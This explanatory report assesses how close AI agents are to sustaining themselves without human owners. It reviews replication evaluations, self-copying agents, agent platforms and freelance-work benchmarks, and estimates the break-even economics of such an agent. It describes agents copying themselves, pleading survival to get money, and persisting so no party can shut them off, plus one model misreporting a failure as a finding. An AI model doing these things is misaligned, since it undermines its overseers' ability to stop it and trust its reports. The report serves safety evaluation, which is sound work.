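# Uneven progress across the capabilities a self-sustaining AI agent would need

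## What an AI agent would need in order to sustain itself

A self-sustaining AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that covers its own costs and keeps itself running without human help. It would have to obtain money, rent and configure its servers, get through the identity checks required for accounts and payments, recover when a step fails, and find another method when the usual one stops working. An agent that can't do all five still depends on people. Safety researchers test for these abilities because an owner can ordinarily stop an unwanted program by switching it off or no longer paying for it, and an agent that needs no owner would remove that option.

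In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call self-sustaining agents a near-term possibility but find only limited evidence that present agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. Both claims can be true because agents already do many of the separate steps well.

### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser and a command line, keeps notes for it between sessions, and runs it in a loop so that the result of each action informs the next decision. Much of a scaffold can be very simple. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how one research laboratory runs agents on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that became popular early in 2026. Text files in the agent's workspace supply its identity,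 memory and working conventions. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality and values, and the model reads it at the start of every session.

Running the model costs money every time, and no agent can avoid this inference cost for long. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for both input and output by the token, a unit about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. A scaffold typically resends the job's history to the model at each step, so a long job can use far more tokens than the finished work contains. Someone who runs a model on rented processors pays by the hour instead.

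To run a model on rented processors, an agent needs a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and run, but the developers of most of the strongest models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the models.

### The definition from 2023

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR) put the idea of a self-sustaining agent into a testable form, which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent with this capacity can make money, buy computing power, install itself on new systems, and notice when a strategy fails and try another.

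The five abilities listed at the outset cover the same ground in finer divisions. Making money is still a single ability, and it includes any way of obtaining money. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay on agents that copy themselves, lists prediction markets, gig work and donations alongside scams. Turning money into computing power becomes two abilities. The agent must know how to order and configure a server, and it must get the host and the payment firm to accept it as a customer. That can mean passing know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the identity checks that banks, payment firms and some platforms make before they open an account. Technical skill doesn't help with these checks, since an agent that can configure a server perfectly may still have no passport to submit.

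Installing itself on a new system belongs with servers, since both require ordering, configuring and starting a machine. Noticing failure and trying something else involves two capabilities, recovery and adaptation. If a disk fills up and the program crashes, recovery means noticing the problem, clearing the disk and carrying on from where the agent was. If the host closes the account and refuses further business, returning to the earlier state doesn't help, so the agent has to adapt by finding an approach it has not used before.

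The 2023 definition also requires an agent to make copies of itself, which a self-sustaining agent could in principle do without. An agent that stays on one server and pays the bill each month sustains itself, but it would be fragile. Qu and colleagues point out that anyone who shuts down that server or account ends the agent, however much money it has. Their own definition therefore includes persistence, the capacity to move or copy across hosts so that no single party can easily turn the agent off. To stay in operation, an agent needs less than that, but it must be able to set itself up elsewhere when a host fails.

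### Cases that look similar

Qu and colleagues define four levels of agent. At the first, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment. At the second, the agent holds its own funds and its expected income covers its costs. At the third, it copies itself faster than others can take the copies down. At the fourth, it also revises its own strategies and code. The levels are useful for sorting claims, but their order is stipulated, and real agents need not progress through them in that order.

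An agent can become able to copy itself well before it can earn money. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives an example in which Alice tells her OpenClaw agent to make a copy of itself on DigitalOcean, a hosting company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her credentials to create a server, copies its personality files there and starts a second instance, which Alice pays for along with the first.

A long run time is weak evidence that an agent can sustain itself. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of a small company that an AI agent operates in scheduled sessions a few times a day, with a budget of $100 and a target of $10,000 in revenue within 60 days. This schedule could continue for years. But a person supplied a prepaid card and opened the accounts, including the bank-side steps that the site says an AI legally cannot do. By the site's figures, the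 business had neither earned nor spent anything by the end of its second day. The agent had been running throughout, so somebody was evidently paying for inference outside the ledger.

The platform iLands shows the same thing on a large scale. It opened on 27 July 2026 and lets people create agents with a name, a memory and goals, which then look for paid work. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) recounts that one agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, a portrait for $20 and pleaded that the payment was vital to its survival. An agent's survival depends on credits that iLands calls tokens, which are unrelated to tokens of text. Smith (2026), who also received such messages, reproduced an explanation by the founder, Kaixin Tang, that about 1,000 credits stand for a dollar of computing, a new agent starts with 3,000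 to 10,000, and the average agent spends about 230 a day. An agent goes dormant when its balance reaches zero, which had happened to only 173 out of more than 27,000.

That survival rate looks high because the platform was only about six weeks old, and most of its agents had not had time to run out of credits. At 230 credits a day, the starting gift lasts between 13 and 43 days. Tang added that the company was covering a lot of the cost itself. The agents do ask strangers for money, but Inc. Russia reports Tang's estimate that users buy about 80 percent of the credits.

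In November 2026, OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* relayed an unverified claim from the social network X. According to the claim, a developer told several AI models that their owner had died, and one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, opened a cryptocurrency wallet, sent out some forty sub-agents and won about $5 in online contests within 30 hours. If this happened, the agent obtained money without being instructed to, which most of the agents on iLands have not been shown to do. But it relied on a software environment that the developer had prepared and an AI subscription that already existed. Forty sub-agents also use many tokens, and nothing in the story indicates that $5 covered their cost.

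Some designs would meet the definition if they worked. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes Automaton, which its creator Sigil Wen announced in February 2026. Automaton starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, pays for servers and processing out of it, and stops when the balance reaches zero. Any program can follow that stopping rule, so the rule doesn't show that Automaton can sustain itself. Automaton would also have to earn money as fast as it spends it, and only accounts kept over months could show whether it does.

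### Holding a model or renting one

How much data an agent has to take with it when it moves depends on whether it holds its own model weights or rents a model through a provider. *Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about a terabyte. An agent that rents its model consists only of the text files that distinguish it from other agents using the same scaffold. For an OpenClaw agent, these come to about 50 kilobytes. Even if a history and a to-do list bring the total to a megabyte, a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second can upload it in about a second. The terabyte would take more than nine days on the same connection.

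An agent that moves its own weights to a new machine needs processors there with enough memory to load them. A rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for a terabyte of weights unless the agent compressed them. Such machines cost money by the hour, even when the agent has no work. An agent that rents its model can run on a small ordinary server, sometimes a free one, and otherwise needs only a paid account with a model provider.

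An agent that does not hold its own model weights depends on other firms. The model provider can detect and block its requests, the host can close its server, and a payment company can cut off its card. The agent may be able to switch to another provider, and the essay expects the choice of suitable models to grow. An agent that holds its own weights does not need a model provider. It must first have stolen the weights if a company keeps them private, but not if the model is open-weight. The essay considers such theft challenging for current models because of the file sizes and the safeguards that some laboratories have introduced. The UK AI Security Institute's replication tests cover both agents that hold their own weights and agents that do not, and a result for one kind should not be treated as a result for the other.

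### How testers score an attempt

The simplest measure is single-run success, the share of tasks an agent completes when it gets one attempt at each. Many testers instead allow several attempts and count a task as passed if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that succeeds one time in five therefore scores 20 percent on single runs and 67 percent when allowed five attempts.

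The higher figure is a fair measure of what a model can do at its best. For programming, where an automatic check can pick out the working version, it may even be the more useful of the two. But it overstates how well an agent performs when it spends real money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that buy data with a digital wallet, and an agent that later corrects its answer does not get its money back. The benchmark adds data fees to inference costs and counts the full cost of a failed payment task as wasted. For a research answer, the wasted share of the cost equals the share of credit the agent missed, so an answer that cost $2 and earned three quarters of the credit wasted 50 cents.

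*ReplicatorBench* (2026) has agents repeat published studies in the social and behavioural sciences (scientific replication, not self-copying). It records a yes-or-no outcome for each of 39 cases and gives partial credit by grading 3,128 checkpoints, about 80 per case. Checkpoints help show where an attempt failed, but they are a poor guide to whether an agent could sustain itself, because an agent that chose a server and prepared the software but failed to pay would meet most of its checkpoints and still have nowhere to run.

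An agent doing paid work must produce work that clients accept. In tests, evaluators usually take the client's place and compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of freelance projects in which they judge the AI's deliverable to be at least as good. This measure is stricter than partial credit, because clients don't pay for partly finished work. However, the evaluators are not real customers, and the agent does not have to find the job, win it or collect the fee.

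### Three levels of evidence

The setting of a test matters as much as the score. Results fall into three levels:

1. The agent passed in a staged test, a controlled environment with simulated or simplified services.
2. The agent passed with real services, but a person helped.
3. The agent passed unaided and repeatedly in the open world, with real accounts, real money and real people on the other side.

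Only an ability at the third level counts as solved.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) is a clear example of a staged test. Its agents have limited resources and need energy to keep running, and they start to produce, trade and support one another without explicit economic instructions. That is a real finding about how agents behave under scarcity, but the experimenters control the energy in the simulation, and the agents don't face demands for refunds or proof of identity.

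Running Unattended could not get past the second level even if its sales grew quickly, because a person opened the accounts. This kind of help is easy to miss because it often comes before the agent starts. It may take a person only ten minutes and still be the one step the agent could not have done.

The third level requires repeated profit because bills recur monthly and a single profitable week may be luck. People also tend to publish the stories of agents that succeeded. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that hype is very hard to tell from fact because people sell guides to making money with agents. Running Unattended, for example, sells one for $39.

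The levels describe the evidence for an ability, so a low level doesn't rule out a more advanced ability. Some abilities could stay at the first level for a long time because responsible testers won't let an agent defraud real people or open real accounts under a false name.

### The starting point in 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a 2023 pilot study by ARC Evals, tested four agents on twelve tasks, ranging from looking things up on Wikipedia to conducting a phishing campaign. Each agent combined a language model, such as GPT-4, with a scaffold that could run commands and use a browser. Of the 48 runs, nine were complete and three partially complete, and all four agents failed eight of the twelve tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. On the harder ones they made some progress, then went wrong and did not recover. People intervened in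 some of the runs. In *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, a researcher describes getting the same results with an agent he wrote himself.

This evidence is dated, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and several generations of models have followed it. ARC Evals warned that its tests could not rule out these abilities in the next generation, and it expected further training of the existing models to produce much more competent agents.

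## Doing work that a client would pay for

An agent could earn money honestly by doing jobs that people already pay freelancers to do. Since early 2025, several research groups have given AI agents such jobs and judged the results. The best scores range from 16 percent to about 80 percent. Much of that spread comes from which jobs each group chose and what it counted as success, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how each test works.

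### Software jobs at their original prices

In February 2025 OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made of 1,488 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had paid $1 million in total. In about half of the tasks, the model writes code to fix a bug or add a feature. In the rest, it acts as the manager and chooses among proposals that freelancers had submitted. For the coding tasks, software engineers wrote tests that use the application as a customer would. The model gets credit for the job's full price if its code passes and no credit otherwise.

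Prices ranged from $50 for fixing a small bug to $32,000 for building a new feature, so the share of jobs a model solves can differ widely from the share of the money it earns. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.2 percent of the coding jobs in the public part of the set. It notionally earned $208,050 of the $500,800 available in that whole part, or about 42 percent, largely because it was better at choosing proposals than at writing code.

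By early 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its newest coding models scored about 80 percent on the coding jobs. That is a very large gain in a year, but there are two reasons to discount it somewhat. All the jobs concern the software of one company, Expensify, whose code is public, so later models' training data may include the fixes. The selection also favours AI, because the coding half includes only jobs whose results a program could check. Freelancers also draw floor plans, edit videos and arrange songs, and no program can reliably judge whether a client would accept that work.

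### How the Remote Labor Index works

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to cover much more of the freelance market. Their benchmark, RLI, is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. It contains 240 projects, each with a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished work a professional delivered. The agent receives the brief and files and has to produce its own version of the finished work.

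The researchers looked for projects in 43 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, chosen because they suited a standardised test. They advertised in each category and bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers, who averaged 2,341 hours and 89 earlier jobs on the platform. The 358 freelancers they recruited supplied 550 projects, at an average of $41 per sample. Another 33 projects came from people outside Upwork who had published good digital work online and agreed to share it, along with their hours and price. After several rounds of checking and cleaning, the final set covers 23 of Upwork's categories. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

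These projects are much larger than the tasks in most AI tests. On average, the professionals took 28.9 hours and charged $632.60 per project, or about $22 an hour. The medians are far lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large projects pull the averages up. Some took over 100 hours, and some cost over $10,000. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would earn well under half of the money.

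The freelancers reported all the hours and prices themselves. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the reported hours correlate well with the pay, which makes the hours more believable.

Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography; work whose value takes time to show, such as improving a site's position in search results; and work that evaluators could not inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They also left out projects that require talking to people, such as tutoring and customer service. Some of this work is probably hard for agents, but back-end programming is close to what they do best. So if agents have an automation rate of 10 percent on RLI, the share of Upwork jobs they could do could be higher or lower than that.

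### Judging as a client would

The researchers first tried scoring with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they settled on an overall judgement. An evaluator reads the brief, opens the professional's files and the agent's, and gives one of three marks. The lowest means a reasonable client would not accept the agent's work as the commissioned job. The middle mark means the work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and the client would accept it. The top mark means it is also better overall than the professional's. The top two marks count towards the automation rate.

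According to the public leaderboard for Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators judge each project independently and the majority decides, with 94.4 percent agreement between evaluators. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. If two evaluators each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random, they would still agree about 95 percent of the time. The agreement figure therefore supports the claim that most deliverables were bad much more strongly than it supports the claim that any particular project succeeded.

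RLI has three other measures, including the total original price of the projects an agent completes and an Elo score, a type of rating used in chess. Evaluators judge which of two agents' deliverables is better, and the Elo score is calculated from their choices. The professionals' score is fixed at 1,000, and a 400-point lead corresponds to 10 to 1 odds of being judged better. The Elo score can show that one agent improves on another even when a client would reject the work of both.

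The last measure, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation, is the fall in the total cost of the whole bundle of projects if the buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful cost of each project) ÷ (sum of the human costs)

Suppose professionals charge $200 for one project and $1,000 for another, and an agent completes the first for $20 but fails the second. The buyer pays $1,020 instead of $1,200, so autoflation is 15 percent. Scale AI describes its version as the saving averaged across projects, which gives 45 percent here because the 90 percent saving on the small project counts as much as the zero saving on the large one. Neither version includes what the agent spent on the failed project, which a buyer may be able to ignore but an agent living on its earnings would have to pay.

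### What went wrong in the first results

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent (six of 240 projects). GPT-5 had a rate of 1.67 percent (four projects) and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.83 percent (two projects). The early agents therefore differed by only a few projects, and the leaderboard gives no confidence intervals.

Scale AI sorted the failures by type. In 45.6 percent of them the work was of poor quality, sometimes what the company calls "child-like". In 35.7 percent it was incomplete, with shortened videos or missing files. Files were corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted in 17.6 percent, and the work was inconsistent in 14.8 percent, such as a house whose design differed from one view to the next. The shares total more than 100 percent because one deliverable can fail in several ways.

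The second and third types are less serious than the first. An agent can learn to open every file before sending it and to check that a video is as long as the client asked. Better tools and more time can help. Poor quality is harder to repair, since the agent has to see that its own drawing looks amateurish. The early successes came mostly in a few kinds of work that existing generators already did well: creating sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, and retrieving data.

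### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

By early 2026 the record had risen slowly to 4.17 percent, set by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork, the company's scaffold for office work. Then it rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent (about 38 of 240 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5.

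The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. That earlier figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6 percent, still far ahead of the other models. Sampling error matters more than the missing projects. If one treats the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work, a score of 15.8 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 21 percent.

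The agents of July 2026 also worked under much better conditions than those of 2025.

| | First runs, 2025 | Runs of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | One hour in total | 24 hours per project |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Scaffold | OpenHands (command line) or a custom desktop setup | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with control of the screen added |
| Software | Little relevant software installed | More than 30 professional applications |

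The newer agents could use a powerful graphics processor when a job needed one. A second agent, the critic, opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief as a demanding client might. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work, and reports that it improved results.

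So the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent doesn't show how much the models themselves improved. Measuring that would require running one of the 2025 models under the 2026 conditions, but the July comparison uses the 2025 models' original scores.

Some evidence suggests that test conditions alone don't explain the increase. The RLI team told Brand and Burnham that it was already using longer time limits and more software when it tested Opus 4.5, which scored only 3.75 percent. And in July, Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of scaffold. Fable 5 had three times the spending limit, but it also costs more per token, and the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Better models probably account for a large part of the increase, but how large is unknown.

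The mixture of models and scaffolds matters less for judging a self-sustaining agent than for comparing models, because an agent in business would use the best scaffold it could get. It would also have to pay for the graphics processor and the critic.

The July results predate GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so 15.8 percent is more likely to understate than overstate what the best agents could now do on these projects.

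### An AI judge that passed too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to try to replace it. The judge is an AI agent that opens both sets of files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the 3.3 percent rate from human evaluation, then applied it to two models it had not yet evaluated.

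The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.33 percent. It ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but overstated how many projects the new models had completed by a factor of two to three.

In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. An evaluator who opens the 3D file sees the problem at once, while an AI judge that can't operate the software well sees only the picture. The Center for AI Safety concludes that AI judges have the same weaknesses as the AI workers they grade, because judging these projects properly requires the same skill with professional software.

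An agent working alone might use a judge like this one to decide which work is good enough to send to clients. Even if the judge recognised all of GPT-5.5's real successes, about 65 percent of the work it passed would be work that people had rejected. For Opus 4.8 the figure would be about 55 percent. A human freelancer who knows that a job went badly can apologise, ask for more time or return the money. An agent that mistakes its failures for successes will send them to clients, and on a marketplace with public ratings, clients may soon stop hiring it. The critic in the July runs helps, but it can make the same mistake.

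### Long jobs are not the hard ones

Taking only small jobs would not help a struggling agent succeed more often on projects like those in RLI. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken and found that the models' success rates were flat, or even rose slightly, as the hours increased. The strategy would make more sense in programming, where the tasks that take people longer are generally the ones that AI fails, a pattern that researchers use to measure progress.

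The reason is that fiddly details take people a long time, but a computer program can produce them very quickly if it can produce them at all. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and found that many were long because of such details. Modelling a pair of earbuds and animating five of their features took a professional 60 hours, and arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a given set of instruments took 30. The Center for AI Safety mentions digital art and coding as work that would take a person hours but takes current models minutes.

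The models still can't do some other jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly. The Center's examples are transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game. Transcription requires hearing pitch and rhythm accurately, and playtesting requires watching a moving screen and reacting in time. A shorter job is no easier for a model that lacks these abilities.

The finding is not very precise, because even Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects, which leaves few in each group. The data could miss a modest downward slope, but there is clearly no steep one. An agent would do better to choose jobs by type of work than by length, and it would need to know what it is bad at. The automated judge's mistakes suggest that current models are poor at recognizing their own weaknesses.

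### Why other benchmarks give much higher scores

AI looks far closer to professional standard on OpenAI's GDPval. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Typical tasks include preparing a price quotation for a medical equipment client, writing up an insurance investigation, and answering a question about a government savings plan. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied 14 percent.

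APEX-Agents, from the recruitment and data company Mercor, falls in between. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The best score in February 2026 was 30 percent, for Opus 4.6. Brand and Burnham put the three benchmarks side by side, and the main differences are these:

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI | Experts wrote them |
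| Usual output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Short text, in about 90 percent of tasks | Office documents and text |
| Material supplied | Only what the job needs | Much more than the job needs | Only what the job needs |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare with human work | AI checks against a list of facts | Experts compare with human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4 percent | 30 percent | 74 percent |

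The table doesn't support task length as an explanation for the scores. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but a much lower score than GDPval, and within RLI the longer projects weren't harder. The grading method can't explain most of the gap between RLI and GDPval either, since both rely on experts who compare the AI's work with a professional's. The two also supply similar material.

The remaining differences are the source of the tasks and the form of the output, which probably matters most. Almost all GDPval tasks produce text or an office file, which language models handle well. RLI leans towards multimedia because the evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result, and models are generally weaker with images, sound and three-dimensional shapes. In the early runs, the agents also had to use free alternatives to Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on Linux.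 An agent that made a video through Google's Veo was limited by Veo's difficulty with lettering.

The source of the tasks also matters. A real client's job contains whatever that client needed. An expert writing a test task tends to choose one with a clear answer, and may also revise it until models fail, as was done for APEX-Agents.

For APEX-Agents, the supplied context is the more likely explanation. The agent has to find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. In one task it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, but some of its files concern another client and privacy laws from other places. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the scaffold held the models back. It offers 79 tools, many of which just wrap ordinary programming libraries that the models can already use, and the model has to manage the list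 of tools itself.

Some GDPval tasks are easier than the real job. About 5 percent assume a date that has now passed. For example, one asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web search can now look up what happened.

Newer results on the original GDPval are scarce. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a successor, GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI benchmark with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this benchmark. Without the absolute scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the score rose from about 60 to 66 or from about 90 to 96.

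### What all three leave out

Brand and Burnham's main criticism of all three benchmarks is that the agent gets one message, works alone and hands in one result. Real clients often don't know quite what they want until they see a first attempt, and working with them means asking questions, sending drafts and making changes. The tasks also lack the policies, history and private data of an actual business. For these reasons, Brand and Burnham expect rising scores to go with more useful assistants, but think even a perfect score would not show that AI could take over whole professions.

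That seems right about professions, but it is a weaker objection to using RLI as evidence about a self-sustaining agent, which only needs enough small, self-contained jobs to pay its bills. Brand and Burnham themselves note that freelance projects naturally come with less context than office work. A better objection is that the RLI researchers had already removed the projects that required dealing with the client. In the open market, the agent wouldn't know in advance which clients would send a complete brief and need no further contact.

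One-shot tests also miss how much feedback can help an agent. UpBench, which Upwork researchers introduced in November 2025, uses completed jobs from the company's marketplace. Expert freelancers break each job into acceptance criteria and mark the agent's work against each one, and the agent can try again with their comments. Upwork selected simple, well-defined jobs on which agents had a reasonable chance, and found that human feedback raised the number they completed. Real clients give feedback too, so an agent whose first attempt is rejected may still keep the job. But UpBench's reviewers are specialists who say exactly what is wrong, while a client who hired a freelancer to avoid doing the work may hire someone else instead.

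The choice of occupations is also debatable. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that fields should not be chosen by their share of the economy, as in GDPval, because AI's effects are so uneven. They say many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their own benchmark covers chip design, quantitative trading, cybersecurity and other fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most. An agent paying for its own inference would have the same reason to prefer valuable work, though work that a client accepts may still not earn the agent a profit.

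### Two-thirds of the requirements

Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own staff's work, so it had people who knew what an acceptable result looks like. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the institute gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, with one attempt at each task and no human help.

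This design answers part of Brand and Burnham's complaint, because the models had to find the relevant context and use ordinary office tools. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch applies the same requirements to its employees' work. But if an employee had submitted any of these deliverables, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

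Work that meets 65 percent of the requirements is worth less than 65 percent of the fee, as the failures show. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Much of such a report may be competent, but a client who believed it would still be worse off. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, produced a chart too cluttered to communicate anything clearly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may have earned their points on the easier requirements.

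Suppose a job has ten requirements, the client insists on all of them, and the agent meets each with probability 0.65. If the requirements are independent, the agent satisfies the client 0.65^10 of the time, or about 1.3 percent. At 0.9 per requirement it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 0.95 about 60 percent. Real requirements aren't independent, since an agent that has understood the brief tends to get many of them right together, so actual acceptance would be higher at the low end. But acceptance still stays close to zero while partial credit climbs through the middle of the scale, and then rises steeply. This is one possible explanation for why RLI scores stayed under 5 percent for months and then reached 15.8 percent. It also means a low acceptance rate isn't very reassuring when partial credit is rising.

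Some newer tests are designed to close the gap by giving no partial credit. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, whose main measure gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Another, AA-AnalystAgent, consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of them correctly on all five independent attempts. Requiring success on all five attempts is much closer to what a paying client wants than counting the best of five.

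Epoch's test makes the models look worse than they are because it excludes some work they can do. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks leaves the ones that AI is more likely to fail. The result still shows that the best models can't yet finish plenty of ordinary office work to standard, but it doesn't show that they fail at all of it.

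In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two next-generation models and four others in November, and still none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Mantell and Stewart report that in the October test, the leading closed models were at their best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. An agent that ran an open-weight model to avoid depending on a provider would therefore have to find clients for noticeably weaker work.

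## From acceptable work to net income

Producing work that a client would accept is only part of earning a living. A self-sustaining agent also has to find a client, sell somewhere that permits AI sellers, win the job against rivals, make the changes the client asks for and collect the fee. It must spend less on all this than it earns. The benchmarks for paid work test very little of this.

### Before and after the work

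Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed direct contact with the client, so a high RLI score is no evidence that an agent can write a convincing proposal or clear up a vague brief. The prices in RLI also come mostly from established sellers. The freelancers had verified Upwork accounts and had earned an average of $23,364 each on the platform. A new agent would need to pass identity checks to get an account, and without a record of past earnings it might have to charge less for the same work.

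A thin record may matter slightly less than it used to. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who gets hired in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, while the hourly rate became more useful. That helps a newcomer who charges little, but a good record keeps most of its value.

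Requests for changes can benefit an agent. It already has the brief and the files, so a revision should cost less than a new job. If revisions cost $30 each and rescue one rejected project in ten, each brings in about $63 on average at RLI's mean price of $632.60. But repeated revisions for one client can use up the whole fee.

Clients pay after the work is done, and sometimes not at all, while the model provider charges for every token as the agent works. An agent therefore needs savings before it starts, even if its business would be profitable in the long run.

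### The break-even price

Suppose a client accepts the agent's work with probability *a* and pays a price *P*, and each attempt costs the agent *C*, whether or not it succeeds. Then:

expected profit per attempt = *aP* − *C*

break-even price = *C* ÷ *a*

The July 2026 results from the Center for AI Safety give acceptance rates and spending caps for two of Anthropic's models. The table uses RLI's mean and median prices and assumes each model spends its whole cap.

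| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 15.8% | 8.33% |
| Spending cap per attempt | $150 | $50 |
| Expected income at the mean price, $632.60 | $100 | $53 |
| Expected profit or loss at the mean price | −$50 | +$3 |
| Expected income at the median price, $200 | $32 | $17 |
| Break-even price | $949 | $600 |

Fable 5 succeeds almost twice as often as Opus 4.8 but loses money because its cost cap is three times as high. Switching to Fable 5 adds about $47 of expected income and up to $100 of cost. On these figures, the switch is profitable only for jobs priced above about $1,340.

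Opus 4.8's $3 profit is too small to mean much. RLI's 240 projects have a total value of $143,991, or about $600 each rather than $632.60, and at $600 the profit disappears. A 10 percent marketplace commission would also turn it into a loss, even at $632.60.

The assumption about costs is probably too pessimistic, since the Center meant most projects to finish below the caps. Fable 5 would break even at the mean price if it spent two-thirds of its cap on average. But the caps may not include the cost of the graphics processor. The prices are also uncertain, because most projects with known dates are up to five years old. Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, but AI may since have lowered what clients will pay.

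### Do agents win the cheaper jobs?

The calculation also assumes that an agent is as likely to succeed on an expensive project as on a cheap one, which the 2025 results give some reason to doubt. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects but notionally earned $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the money available, because its six successes had an average price of $287. If successes by Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same average price, Fable 5's expected income would be $45 per attempt instead of $100, and Opus 4.8's would be $24.

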